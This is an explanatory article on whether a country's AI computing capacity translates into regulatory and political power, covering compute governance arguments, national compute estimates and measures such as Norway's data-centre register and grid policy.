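# Does a nation's computing power amount to political power in AI governance?

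## The claim and the argument behind it

Compute is the computing capacity used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the hardware that supplies it. Most of it is in large data centres full of specialised chips. Governments subsidise it, restrict its export and worry about depending on other countries for it. Researchers ask whether a country that has none can still make its own rules for AI. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that "a nation's computational power then equals, to an extent, its political power."

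The "then" refers to a condition in the previous sentence, which says that if compute becomes a critical point of control over AI, data centres, chip factories and power grids may turn out to be essential for "retaining independent regulatory agency". That phrase means a state's ability to set and enforce its own rules for AI. So the claim is conditional, and it is mostly about keeping a power that states already have. The words "to an extent" leave room for political power that doesn't depend on chips. Without these qualifications, the sentence would make the much stronger claim that whoever has the most hardware makes the rules, which the paper does not argue.

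Writers on digitalisation in the 1990s expected success in the "knowledge economy" to depend on skill and creativity, and thought poorer countries could skip the costly infrastructure of the industrial age. AI has turned attention back to physical infrastructure. Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early study of hardware as a tool for AI policy. The worry behind the 2024 claim is clearest in Lehdonvirta's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* (2023), an essay that the paper cites. Lehdonvirta argues that Britain relies on data centres owned by a handful of foreign companies, and may therefore lack the autonomy to steer frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) towards its own values and objectives.

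### Chips, data centres and models

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, with instructions for computing with them. During training, hardware processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Inference is the running of the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but users ask for so many answers that inference takes up most AI compute, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A trained model is a file, and if the developer publishes its parameters, anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Such a model is called open-weight.

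Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had taken 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train. The largest training runs probably passed that mark in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

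An accelerator is a chip made for this arithmetic. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia leads in designing, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A GPU can do many calculations at once, which makes it far better suited to AI than an ordinary processor. According to Lehdonvirta, a single GPU from a high-end home computer would still need about 288 years to train ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 GPUs, which shortens the job to days.

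Thousands of accelerators have to work together as one machine, so their owners house them in data centres, industrial buildings as large as several football fields with heavy power and cooling equipment. Most AI developers do not own enough compute, so they rent it from cloud companies. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in China. Cloud companies sell compute by cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area, usually named after a nearby city. The customer chooses the region and therefore the country where the computation happens.

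### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the claim runs as follows.

1. Governments can get a hold on compute, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it.
2. Compute has to stand somewhere. It therefore falls under territorial jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over what happens on its soil, which is the most enforceable kind of jurisdiction and one that every state has.
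3. Countries have very unequal amounts of compute on their soil.
4. So the states that host it can regulate AI in ways that other states cannot.

The case for step 1 comes from Sastry and colleagues and is still the standard one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats it almost point for point. Compute is detectable because a large AI cluster needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. But an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and a regulator that finds a data centre still does not know which models run in it. To find out, the regulator needs the operator to monitor its customers and report on them, which takes away some of their privacy.

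Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at once. By contrast, anyone with a copy of data or an algorithm can make another for almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Quantifiability is the simplest of the properties, since inspectors can count chips and each chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth.

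The fourth property is the small number of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC depends on machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML was still the only maker of these machines in June 2026, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US commission on China wrote for Congress. A step like this, with so few suppliers that one state can cut others off, is a chokepoint. A high market share alone does not prove that a chokepoint exists. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, points out that a high share may not give a firm the power to raise prices if new firms can enter easily or the buyers are powerful.

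Sastry and colleagues' argument does not fully support the use that Lehdonvirta and colleagues make of it. Detectability, excludability and quantifiability help any state with a data centre on its territory, but concentrated supply mainly helps the few states that can block the sale of chips, or of the tools and materials for making them. A country that hosts a thousand imported accelerators gains nothing if only one company could have made them, and may well be worse off.

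Step 2 relies on the law being easier to enforce at home. A state's police and courts can reach a building on its own soil, but the state will struggle to enforce rules for computers abroad, and other states may contest those rules. But location is only one basis for authority. Under the nationality principle, a state also has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, criticise the 2024 paper for framing the matter only in terms of territory. They add that a legal claim based on either territory or nationality gives a state control only when combined with enforcement power, the cooperation of companies and international agreements.

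Lehdonvirta and colleagues concede the omission and leave it for future work. It matters a good deal to their claim, because the British data centres in the 2023 essay are in Britain. If Britain still lacks autonomy, the reason must be who owns them. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu returned to the point in their 2025 paper *AI Compute Sovereignty*, which separately examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationalities of its owners, and the nationalities of the chip vendors. A country can do well on one count and badly on another. That gives three positions a state can hold: host state, where the data centre is located; home state, where the cloud operator or AI developer has its headquarters; and supplier state, which can stop the hardware from being sold.

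Nobody seriously disputes step 3. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. These figures cover computing of every kind. For AI in particular, the 2024 paper's census of six cloud companies, conducted in 2023, found GPUs for rent in only 30 countries.

How much hosting compute matters to a state depends on its other means of regulating AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge two. The United States has jurisdiction over the leading developers, and the European Union has jurisdiction over a market that developers do not want to lose. Compute is the route for states with neither advantage. But poorer countries without developers or big markets mostly lack data centres too, so the unequal distribution in step 3 weakens the hope that compute would spread power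 over AI more evenly.

There are serious doubts about whether compute will remain an effective point of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls it useful at present but is not certain this will last, because better algorithms may cut the compute that dangerous AI needs and developers may spread their work over many untracked sites. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that simple rules apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where a regulator only has to notice that a very large run is under way. Once much of the improvement in models comes from compute used later, including during inference, the regulator has to learn what the compute is for, which is more intrusive and technically harder. The same paper still expects some broader form of compute governance (monitoring, allocating or restricting compute in order to regulate AI)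 to be necessary, because using more compute remains a fairly reliable way to make models more capable.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects step 1 for most domestic purposes. It accepts that compute rules can serve some domestic aims, but argues that compute governance "simply is not suitable" as the basis of a general regime for frontier AI. Denying chips to one's own economy would be senseless, it says, and a device on each chip to check for malicious use would amount to a government-mandated security hole. This objection is strong against inspecting computations on the chip, but weaker against milder measures, such as asking cloud companies to report very large training runs.

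### Building AI and governing it

Debates about compute often confuse what matters most for building AI with what matters most for governing it. Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to combine them. People disagree about which of these matters most. Between 2010 and early 2023, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* argues that data and compute have become the decisive assets, ahead of talent or new designs alone. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from people with a better idea. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

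A regulator needs to be able to find an input, measure it and keep it from someone. Sastry and colleagues rate the four inputs on that basis.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

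These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the broad ordering is hard to fault. A better algorithm may improve a model more than another ten thousand chips would, but a government cannot stop an algorithm at a border. Compute could remain the easiest ingredient to regulate even if talent turned out to be the scarcest. But if developers came to need very little compute, control over it would matter little, even if the chips were easy to count.

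Location also matters differently to the two questions. Access to compute may be enough for building AI, but step 2 of the argument requires the hardware to be on the state's own soil. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders", and experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that developers can usually send training work to American cloud regions without much loss of performance. A company in a country with no accelerators can therefore build AI on rented foreign machines, but renting them does not give its government jurisdiction over them.

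### Four kinds of political power

"Political power" in the 2024 claim covers several things that a state may have in very different amounts. One is the power to make rules at home, which is the closest to what Lehdonvirta and colleagues call regulatory agency. Norway, for example, requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. The rule works because the operator has a building in Norway. *Programmable Sovereignty* offers another reason why hardware might protect domestic rules. It argues that a modest amount of pooled compute makes them more credible, because a state with no fallback capacity may find its rules ignored just when they matter most. This argument is about bargaining, and it would hold even if the state never inspected a data centre.

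A state influences AI development abroad when its decisions change what developers in other countries build. Lehdonvirta and colleagues imagine a host state that requires an audit of algorithms and data sets before anyone may train a model in its cloud regions. A foreign developer who rented compute there would have to comply, and the resulting model would carry the effects into other markets. But the developer could choose a region in another country instead, so this power is less secure than the first.

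The power to withhold is the ability to deny others chips, cloud services or finished models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer to comply (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department dropped the restriction at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Washington could do this because Anthropic is a US company. The order did not depend on where the data centres were, so it supports the idea that AI gives states power over one another, but it does not show that hosting compute gives them that power.

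Weight in international negotiations is the hardest of the four to observe. The Tony Blair Institute argues that countries gain leverage by becoming indispensable in one part of the AI ecosystem, even if they do not control the rest. For example, an agreement to limit the production of advanced chips could hardly work without the Netherlands, where ASML is based. That would give the Dutch government a strong bargaining position even if the country had no large AI data centres.

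## Who has the compute, and how it is counted

How much compute a country has depends on what counts as the country's own. A data centre can stand in Ireland, belong to Microsoft and run on chips that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. Hawkins and colleagues therefore split "compute sovereignty", a phrase governments use loosely, into the three levels named earlier: territory, the owners' nationality and the chip vendors' nationality.

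The first level is about host states and the second about home states. The third is only a rough guide to supplier states, because a vendor is the company that designs and sells the chip. An Nvidia GPU therefore counts as American, which leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes it, and the Netherlands, which supplies the ASML machines that TSMC needs.

Britain ranks high when compute is counted by location, but lower when it is counted by who owns the cloud providers or who makes the chips. In October 2023 it had six cloud regions belonging to the largest American and Chinese providers, and two of those regions rented out GPUs good enough for training large models. Few countries had more, but the providers were all foreign, and so was Nvidia, which made the GPUs. China did well on location and ownership, though its cloud regions also ran on American chips. The United States is strong on all three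 measures.

To pass the 2025 study's combined test of location and ownership, quoted in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a country must have data centres on its soil that a domestic company operates. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries passed. But the study covered only American, Chinese and European providers, so Japan and India could not have passed whatever they had built. The study includes the caveat that smaller local providers may add a good deal to their home markets.

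The same split between ownership and location appears in the rest of the supply chain, which *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides into 137 elements. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in it, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are in Vietnam, including a stage of chip assembly and testing. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with requirements for both European ownership and local hosting that vary with how sensitive the infrastructure is.

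Hawkins and colleagues do not rank the three levels, because the right one depends on what a government wants. For example, attracting foreign-owned data centres may make a country's supply of compute more secure, but the country has to provide the electricity, water and land.

### Counting cloud regions

The figures behind the 2024 claim are now mostly of historical interest. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer interfaces of the six big American and Chinese cloud companies to list every cloud region and check which of five Nvidia GPU models a customer could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs.

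Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer in each. The H100 (2023) and A100 (2020) were suited to training large models. The V100 (2017) was often too slow for that but could still run trained models. The United States, China and 15 other countries had H100s or A100s, and they called the 15 others the "Compute North". Another 13 countries had only V100s and made up the "Compute South". The remaining countries had no GPUs to rent from any of the six companies and made up the "Compute Desert".

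The names follow the usual division between a rich Global North and a poorer Global South, but the groups don't match it exactly. India was in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South. The Compute Desert included Norway and the United Arab Emirates as well as the world's poorest countries. Based on the results in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, even in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only 17 of the 38 members had GPU regions.

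To explain the pattern, the team interviewed ten experts: two from policy, three from cloud companies and five from research. One said that very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so it makes sense to concentrate the strongest machines in a few places. The first big group of such customers was in the United States, so the strongest machines went there, and they stayed because they were easy to rent from abroad. Inference is more spread out because distance causes delay, which users of a voice assistant would notice. US export controls explain part of China's position, but not why most other countries also had older chips. These explanations are plausible, but the team found the experts through its own professional networks, and interviews like these can't test the causes they suggest.

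A few rows from the census show the trouble with counting regions.

| Country | Cloud regions | With any GPU | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China had 27 GPU regions and the United States had 22. But no Chinese region offered an H100 and only nine offered an A100, so China almost certainly had less compute. The method gives a region with a few racks of V100s the same weight as one with thousands of H100s. Cloud companies keep secret how many GPUs each region has, and none of the ten experts could or would supply a number, although they generally agreed that American regions had more GPUs of any given type. The OECD, which has adopted the method for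 its own statistics, names this as the method's main limitation.

Finland's zero is misleading in another way, because the census covered only public clouds, which are commercial services open to any paying customer. It left out government machines such as LUMI, a European public supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. It also left out private clusters, including Meta's, for which the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s. One of the experts thought that any restricted GPUs smuggled into China would end up in private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly offered them would endanger its business with Nvidia.

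The census also left out Google's TPUs, for what the paper calls logistical reasons. Leaving them out would create a very large gap today. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware and other inputs behind AI. Most of the newer figures on national compute come from Epoch AI.

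For the 2025 follow-up, the Oxford team added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies together had about 70% of the world market and 225 cloud regions. Of those regions, 132 offered accelerators, and these were spread across 33 countries. In 24 of the countries the hardware was suitable for training, and in the other nine only for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27.

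The changes since 2023 are weak evidence of real shifts in compute. The EU's total more than doubled, but some of that increase must come from adding European companies to the list. In South America, the 2025 study found accelerators only in Brazil, while the earlier census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. The cloud companies may have retired those chips, or the researchers may no longer have considered them relevant to AI. The EU has one more region than the United States, but that doesn't show which of them has more compute.

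### Counting computing power

Because chips differ, computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the world total as 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a figure that has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Researchers have tried several ways of dividing this total among countries. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of AI supercomputers (large clusters of accelerators working together) and added up their performance by location. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, and the gaps are probably not random. China's share of the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15% by March 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the rise was real or came from missing data. The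 Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is known about China's computing infrastructure.

A newer method uses trade records to track AI chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a bare piece of silicon into a usable component, so the records can show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents the results, which also include the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI has a third dataset on the companies that own the chips, and estimates from it that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

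| What the researchers counted | Date | United States | China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with accelerators | 2025 | 20% | 17% | Nine public cloud companies |
| Performance of AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | 10–20% of world total |
| Computing power of chips, by country of arrival | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Customs records and Chinese production |
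| Computing power of chips, by owner | End of 2025 | at least 71% | no comparable figure | Chips from five large designers |

The customs estimate is the best of these for location, since it doesn't rely on owners to announce their clusters. It puts about 18% of the world's AI compute outside the United States and China, though those other countries had 64% of the accelerator-equipped cloud regions in 2025. Differences in date and in the kinds of compute covered can hardly account for such a large gap. Many countries host some AI compute, but very few host a lot. The concentration is also increasing. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

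The American position is even stronger when measured by ownership. Richardson, Yi and colleagues' study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States found that US companies ran 48% of them by value. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. By Stanford's figures, Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest, and Huawei had a small but growing share. A country with a sizeable share of the world's cloud regions may therefore have almost nothing at the second and third levels.

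### How wrong the shares could be

China's share is the hardest to estimate. According to the same Taiwanese report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, because it depends more on weaker chips. Measuring arithmetic power in H100-equivalents is fairer than counting chips, but it ignores how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory, which inference often depends on. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 (a later version of the H100) but very fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at inference.

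China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If a scale based on inference counted each H20 as one H100, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million. That scale would also change the value of everyone else's chips, so China's share would not necessarily rise. But inference takes up most AI compute, and a unit designed around training measures it poorly. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

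Smuggling is a second source of error. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The low and high estimates imply totals of about 1.6 million and 2.9 million, or 9% and 17% of Stanford's world figure. The calculation is rough because the two sources may not refer to the same date, but it shows that a single figure such as 10% is too precise.

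Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from buyers and shippers who diverted chips, and some from the resale market inside China, where journalists have seen contracts and photographed the hardware. Epoch AI points out that the two kinds of evidence may cover some of the same chips. China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the mismatch as a possible sign of smuggling. An estimate based on Malaysia's export records would have placed most of those servers in the wrong country.

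Lists of individual data centres provide only a limited check on the totals. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch's July 2026 list had more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction, and that only three of the top 60 were in China. The sites came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The other 73% could be distributed differently, especially if Chinese companies spread their chips over smaller or less visible sites. The listed sites also vary widely in capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

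Those figures also imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Stanford reported the same year. Unfinished sites may account for some of the difference, but much of it is probably growth, since the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months. Any national share therefore holds only for the date it was measured. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* warns that delivered chips may take time to be installed, so even an accurate sales record can overstate working capacity. Epoch's totals also leave out the smaller chip designers.

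This uncertainty does not put the American lead in doubt. Even if China had 17% of the world's AI compute, it would be far behind the United States, which has more than 70%. The uncertainty matters more for smaller countries, because most published estimates give no figure for them and a few large data centres could change their position within a year.

### Who can switch the machines off, and what they do

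Even a perfect inventory would not show who can turn the machines off. For a data centre in Ireland, that depends on who runs its control systems, what its contracts allow and which governments can give orders to the operator. Liu and Turobov warn that a local headquarters or local production does not by itself establish government control. Pilz and colleagues add that a supercomputer's location does not settle who may use it, since capacity on many supercomputers is rented out through the cloud.

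Most frontier developers use chips that belong to others, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), so counting chips by owner does not show who uses them. Epoch AI also found in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to purposes other than the work of the leading AI companies. A country could therefore have a large amount of AI compute on its soil but little frontier training to regulate.

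In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting unused in Hong Kong warehouses because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Measured in H100-equivalents, they equal close to a third of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Whether to include them in China's total, Hong Kong's or no one's depends on what the count is for.

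The nationality of the hardware also doesn't show whose AI is running on it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. When an American cloud company runs one of these models on its Nvidia GPUs, the owner and the chips are American, but a Chinese developer trained the model.

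## What a state can do with the data centres on its soil

Sastry and colleagues divide what a government can do with compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means finding out who is building and running AI. Allocation means influencing which systems developers build, and how fast, for example by steering compute towards projects with public benefits. Enforcement means making developers follow the rules.

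To govern AI through the data centres on its soil, a state needs help from whoever runs them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies and other compute providers duties like those of banks and airlines, which already keep records on customers, check identities and refuse service to some people. Providers would also have to protect models and data from theft. Its case study is the United States, where the largest providers have their headquarters. A state that hosts only foreign operators would have less leverage to get the same cooperation.

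### From a register to a shutdown

The mildest measure is a register of facilities, for which operators must report where each data centre is, who runs it and how much electricity it can draw. If they don't, the grid company's meters will still show any large site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed published research on 20 ways of checking or controlling AI hardware, and rated power monitoring as usable now for finding large sites. But meters can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often they would raise a false alarm.

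The state can require reports of how much compute each large training run uses. It needs these from both the developer and the provider so that it can compare them. Providers' billing records already contain most of the necessary information. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days and runs them at 40% of full speed, the training run uses about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times the level at which the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on a model's developer.

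Providers can also tell roughly what kind of job is running. In research that Ansari reviews, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their jobs.

Customer checks connect the reports to real companies. The provider has to establish the customer's legal identity, owners and purpose, which is ordinary paperwork. But a customer turned away by one provider can go to another, or split a job among several, so somebody has to pool the records. One proposal that Ansari describes would have providers count only chip-hours and raise a warning when a customer approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Heim and colleagues would exempt small customers but include companies that run their own data centres, because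 otherwise a developer could avoid the checks by using its own.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues imagine an audit before training, ending in a certificate of compliance with local rules. This would demand much more, because the state would have to know what is in the data, how the developer plans to use it and what counts as a pass, and the developer would have to reveal trade secrets. Auditors couldn't test how the model behaves, because it wouldn't exist yet. They could only examine the data, the training method, the security of the site and the developer's safety plans.

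They would then have to check that the run that starts is the one they approved. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't verify what data a run uses without direct access to the customer's code and data. One possible solution is proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model and records which data came next. An inspector can then repeat parts of the training and see whether the results match. Ansari rates this as still needing research. It would be easier to apply a weaker rule that makes the provider refuse a very large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

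A state needs almost no new technology to shut down a computing job. Cloud companies already suspend accounts and stop jobs, so the state only has to know which customer is breaking the rules and get the operator to act. The operator could also reduce the customer's share of the chips, or hold the job until it is approved. If the operator refuses, the state can cut off the electricity, but the same building may serve hospitals and banks. The Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, a chapter of its data-centre strategy, warns that a single interruption at a data centre can cause large financial losses or threaten public services. A shutdown also doesn't destroy the half-trained model, so a developer with a saved copy can continue training it in another country.

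### Training hosts and inference hosts

Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect a state's powers over the data centres on its soil to reach further if the country has training hardware. If the state makes a developer remove certain data before training, the rule affects every copy of the finished model, including copies sold in countries with no such rule. A state that hosts only inference hardware can forbid its data centres to run an existing model, but the developer can run an identical copy elsewhere.

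A state that hosts inference can't fully control which models its residents use, because they can use models that run abroad. Delay and the cost of moving data discourage this for some uses, but someone who leaves an AI agent to work on a program for an hour won't notice an extra fifth of a second. To keep a model away from its residents, the state also needs rules for the people who sell or use it, and it can make those rules without hosting inference.

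A state that hosts training can also lose influence over a model once it leaves the country. After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A developer could comply with the host's audit, take the trained model abroad and fine-tune it on the data the host had excluded. Ansari lists fine-tuning among the known ways around rules based on training compute, along with transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one. So a host's rule affects models worldwide only if developers have no strong reason to undo its effects.

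### When a developer would rather leave

Suppose a host state requires an audit before any large training run, and a developer is about to spend $200 million on rented chips there. (All figures are invented.) The audit costs $2 million and delays the start by four weeks. Each day of delay costs $1 million in lost revenue, so complying costs $30 million. A data centre abroad has spare capacity, no audit rule and prices that are 5% higher. Moving would cost an extra $10 million in rent, plus $1 million to transfer the data and adapt the software, so the developer would save $19 million by leaving.

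If the foreign data centre is full for the next 90 days, waiting raises the cost of moving from $11 million to $101 million. Staying costs $30 million, so the developer stays and accepts the audit. It also stays if the foreign data centre has room but the other country has adopted the same rule, because moving then costs $41 million.

The host's lever therefore holds on this condition:

cost of complying here ≤ cost of moving + cost of complying there

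"There" means the cheapest alternative with enough room for the run, and the cost of moving includes any wait. The condition also limits how strict a rule can be. Even if another country has spare capacity and no such rule, this host could still impose an audit that costs the developer up to $11 million, such as one with a $2 million fee and a nine-day delay. A rule shared by many countries fails if one country with enough spare chips stays out. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption".

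Developers can usually train models well on machines abroad, but some things make moving harder. Some cloud regions have so few GPUs that only a small number of customers can use them, or developers can train only models of limited size there in a reasonable time, so a frontier developer has fewer places to go than a small one. Some data can't legally leave a region, and one expert interviewed for the 2024 paper expected European public bodies and companies to need large training runs on data that has to stay in Europe. A developer that owns its data centre also can't move the building, so a state has more leverage over existing sites than over planned ones.

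The host's share of the world's AI compute matters most. The United States has about 72%, by the customs estimate, so a developer that leaves a small host can look for capacity there. A developer that wants to leave the United States has to find capacity in the other 28%, more than a third of which is in China. An American audit rule would therefore be much harder to escape than the same rule in Norway or Ireland.

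### What host states have done

Norway says it was the first European country to set up a national register of data centres, according to the trade publication DCD (2025). *Forskrift om datasenter* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2024), a regulation from the country's digitalisation ministry, took effect on 1 January 2025. It requires registration from all commercial operators and from organisations with an in-house data centre that subscribes to more than 0.5 megawatts of power. They report the location, the services on offer, the power subscription, any public bodies among their customers and the share of electricity that will go to mining cryptocurrency. An operator may open as soon as it has sent in the form, without waiting for approval.

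Norway's regulator, Nkom, can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense and fine the operator up to 5% of turnover. In a crisis it can also order operators to run their services with staff and technology in Norway, which could matter a great deal if a foreign company normally runs those services from abroad. On 7 August 2026 the register listed 115 data centres and 61 commercial operators, according to *Datasenternæringen i Norge*, a fact sheet from the Norwegian research foundation Fafo. Nkom inspected documents from 17 operators in autumn 2025, partly to introduce itself to the industry.

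None of this shows the government who is training which models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote that operators must give basic details of their workloads, but the regulation requires only a description of services. Datacenter Forum's *Existing Norwegian data centers have till July to register with Nkom* (2025) explains that the rules don't cover customers' servers or the services running on them.

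Since 1 July 2026, data centre operators in Norway have had to keep up-to-date records of their customers' names, contact details and equipment, and to disclose them to Nkom, the security services and the police under certain conditions (CMS, *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation*, 2026). The government wanted the records because foreign states had rented servers in Norway while posing as legitimate businesses, and could attack targets from them. The records may not identify AI developers, however, because many Norwegian operators rent out space to customers who own the machines. If the customer is a cloud company, the operator's records will name that company and not the developer that rents its chips.

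Norway's strongest influence over the industry so far comes from electricity, so it is an example of allocation more than visibility. According to Fafo, large data centres had just under 800 megawatts of grid capacity in June 2026. Data-centre projects had reserved another 3,796 megawatts and were queuing for 8,047 more, so planned capacity was about 15 times connected capacity.

In November, Norway's national grid operator, Statnett, stopped granting data centres new reservations of grid capacity until 1 August 2027 at the latest (Enerdata, *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway*, 2026). Only six of the 24 reservations due before that date can go ahead as normal (Sævold, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*, 2026).

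At the same time, the government announced that it aims to introduce licences for data centres and to favour "socially useful" ones (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). It hasn't decided what "socially useful" means. According to *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026), it is considering the approach of Denmark, which has put a definition into law. Two parties in parliament wanted to stop new data centres, but in early December they voted for a compromise that doesn't halt them. *Fra hasteforslag om datasenterstans til forlik* (Sævold, 2026) adds that several measures have to be in place before Statnett's pause ends.

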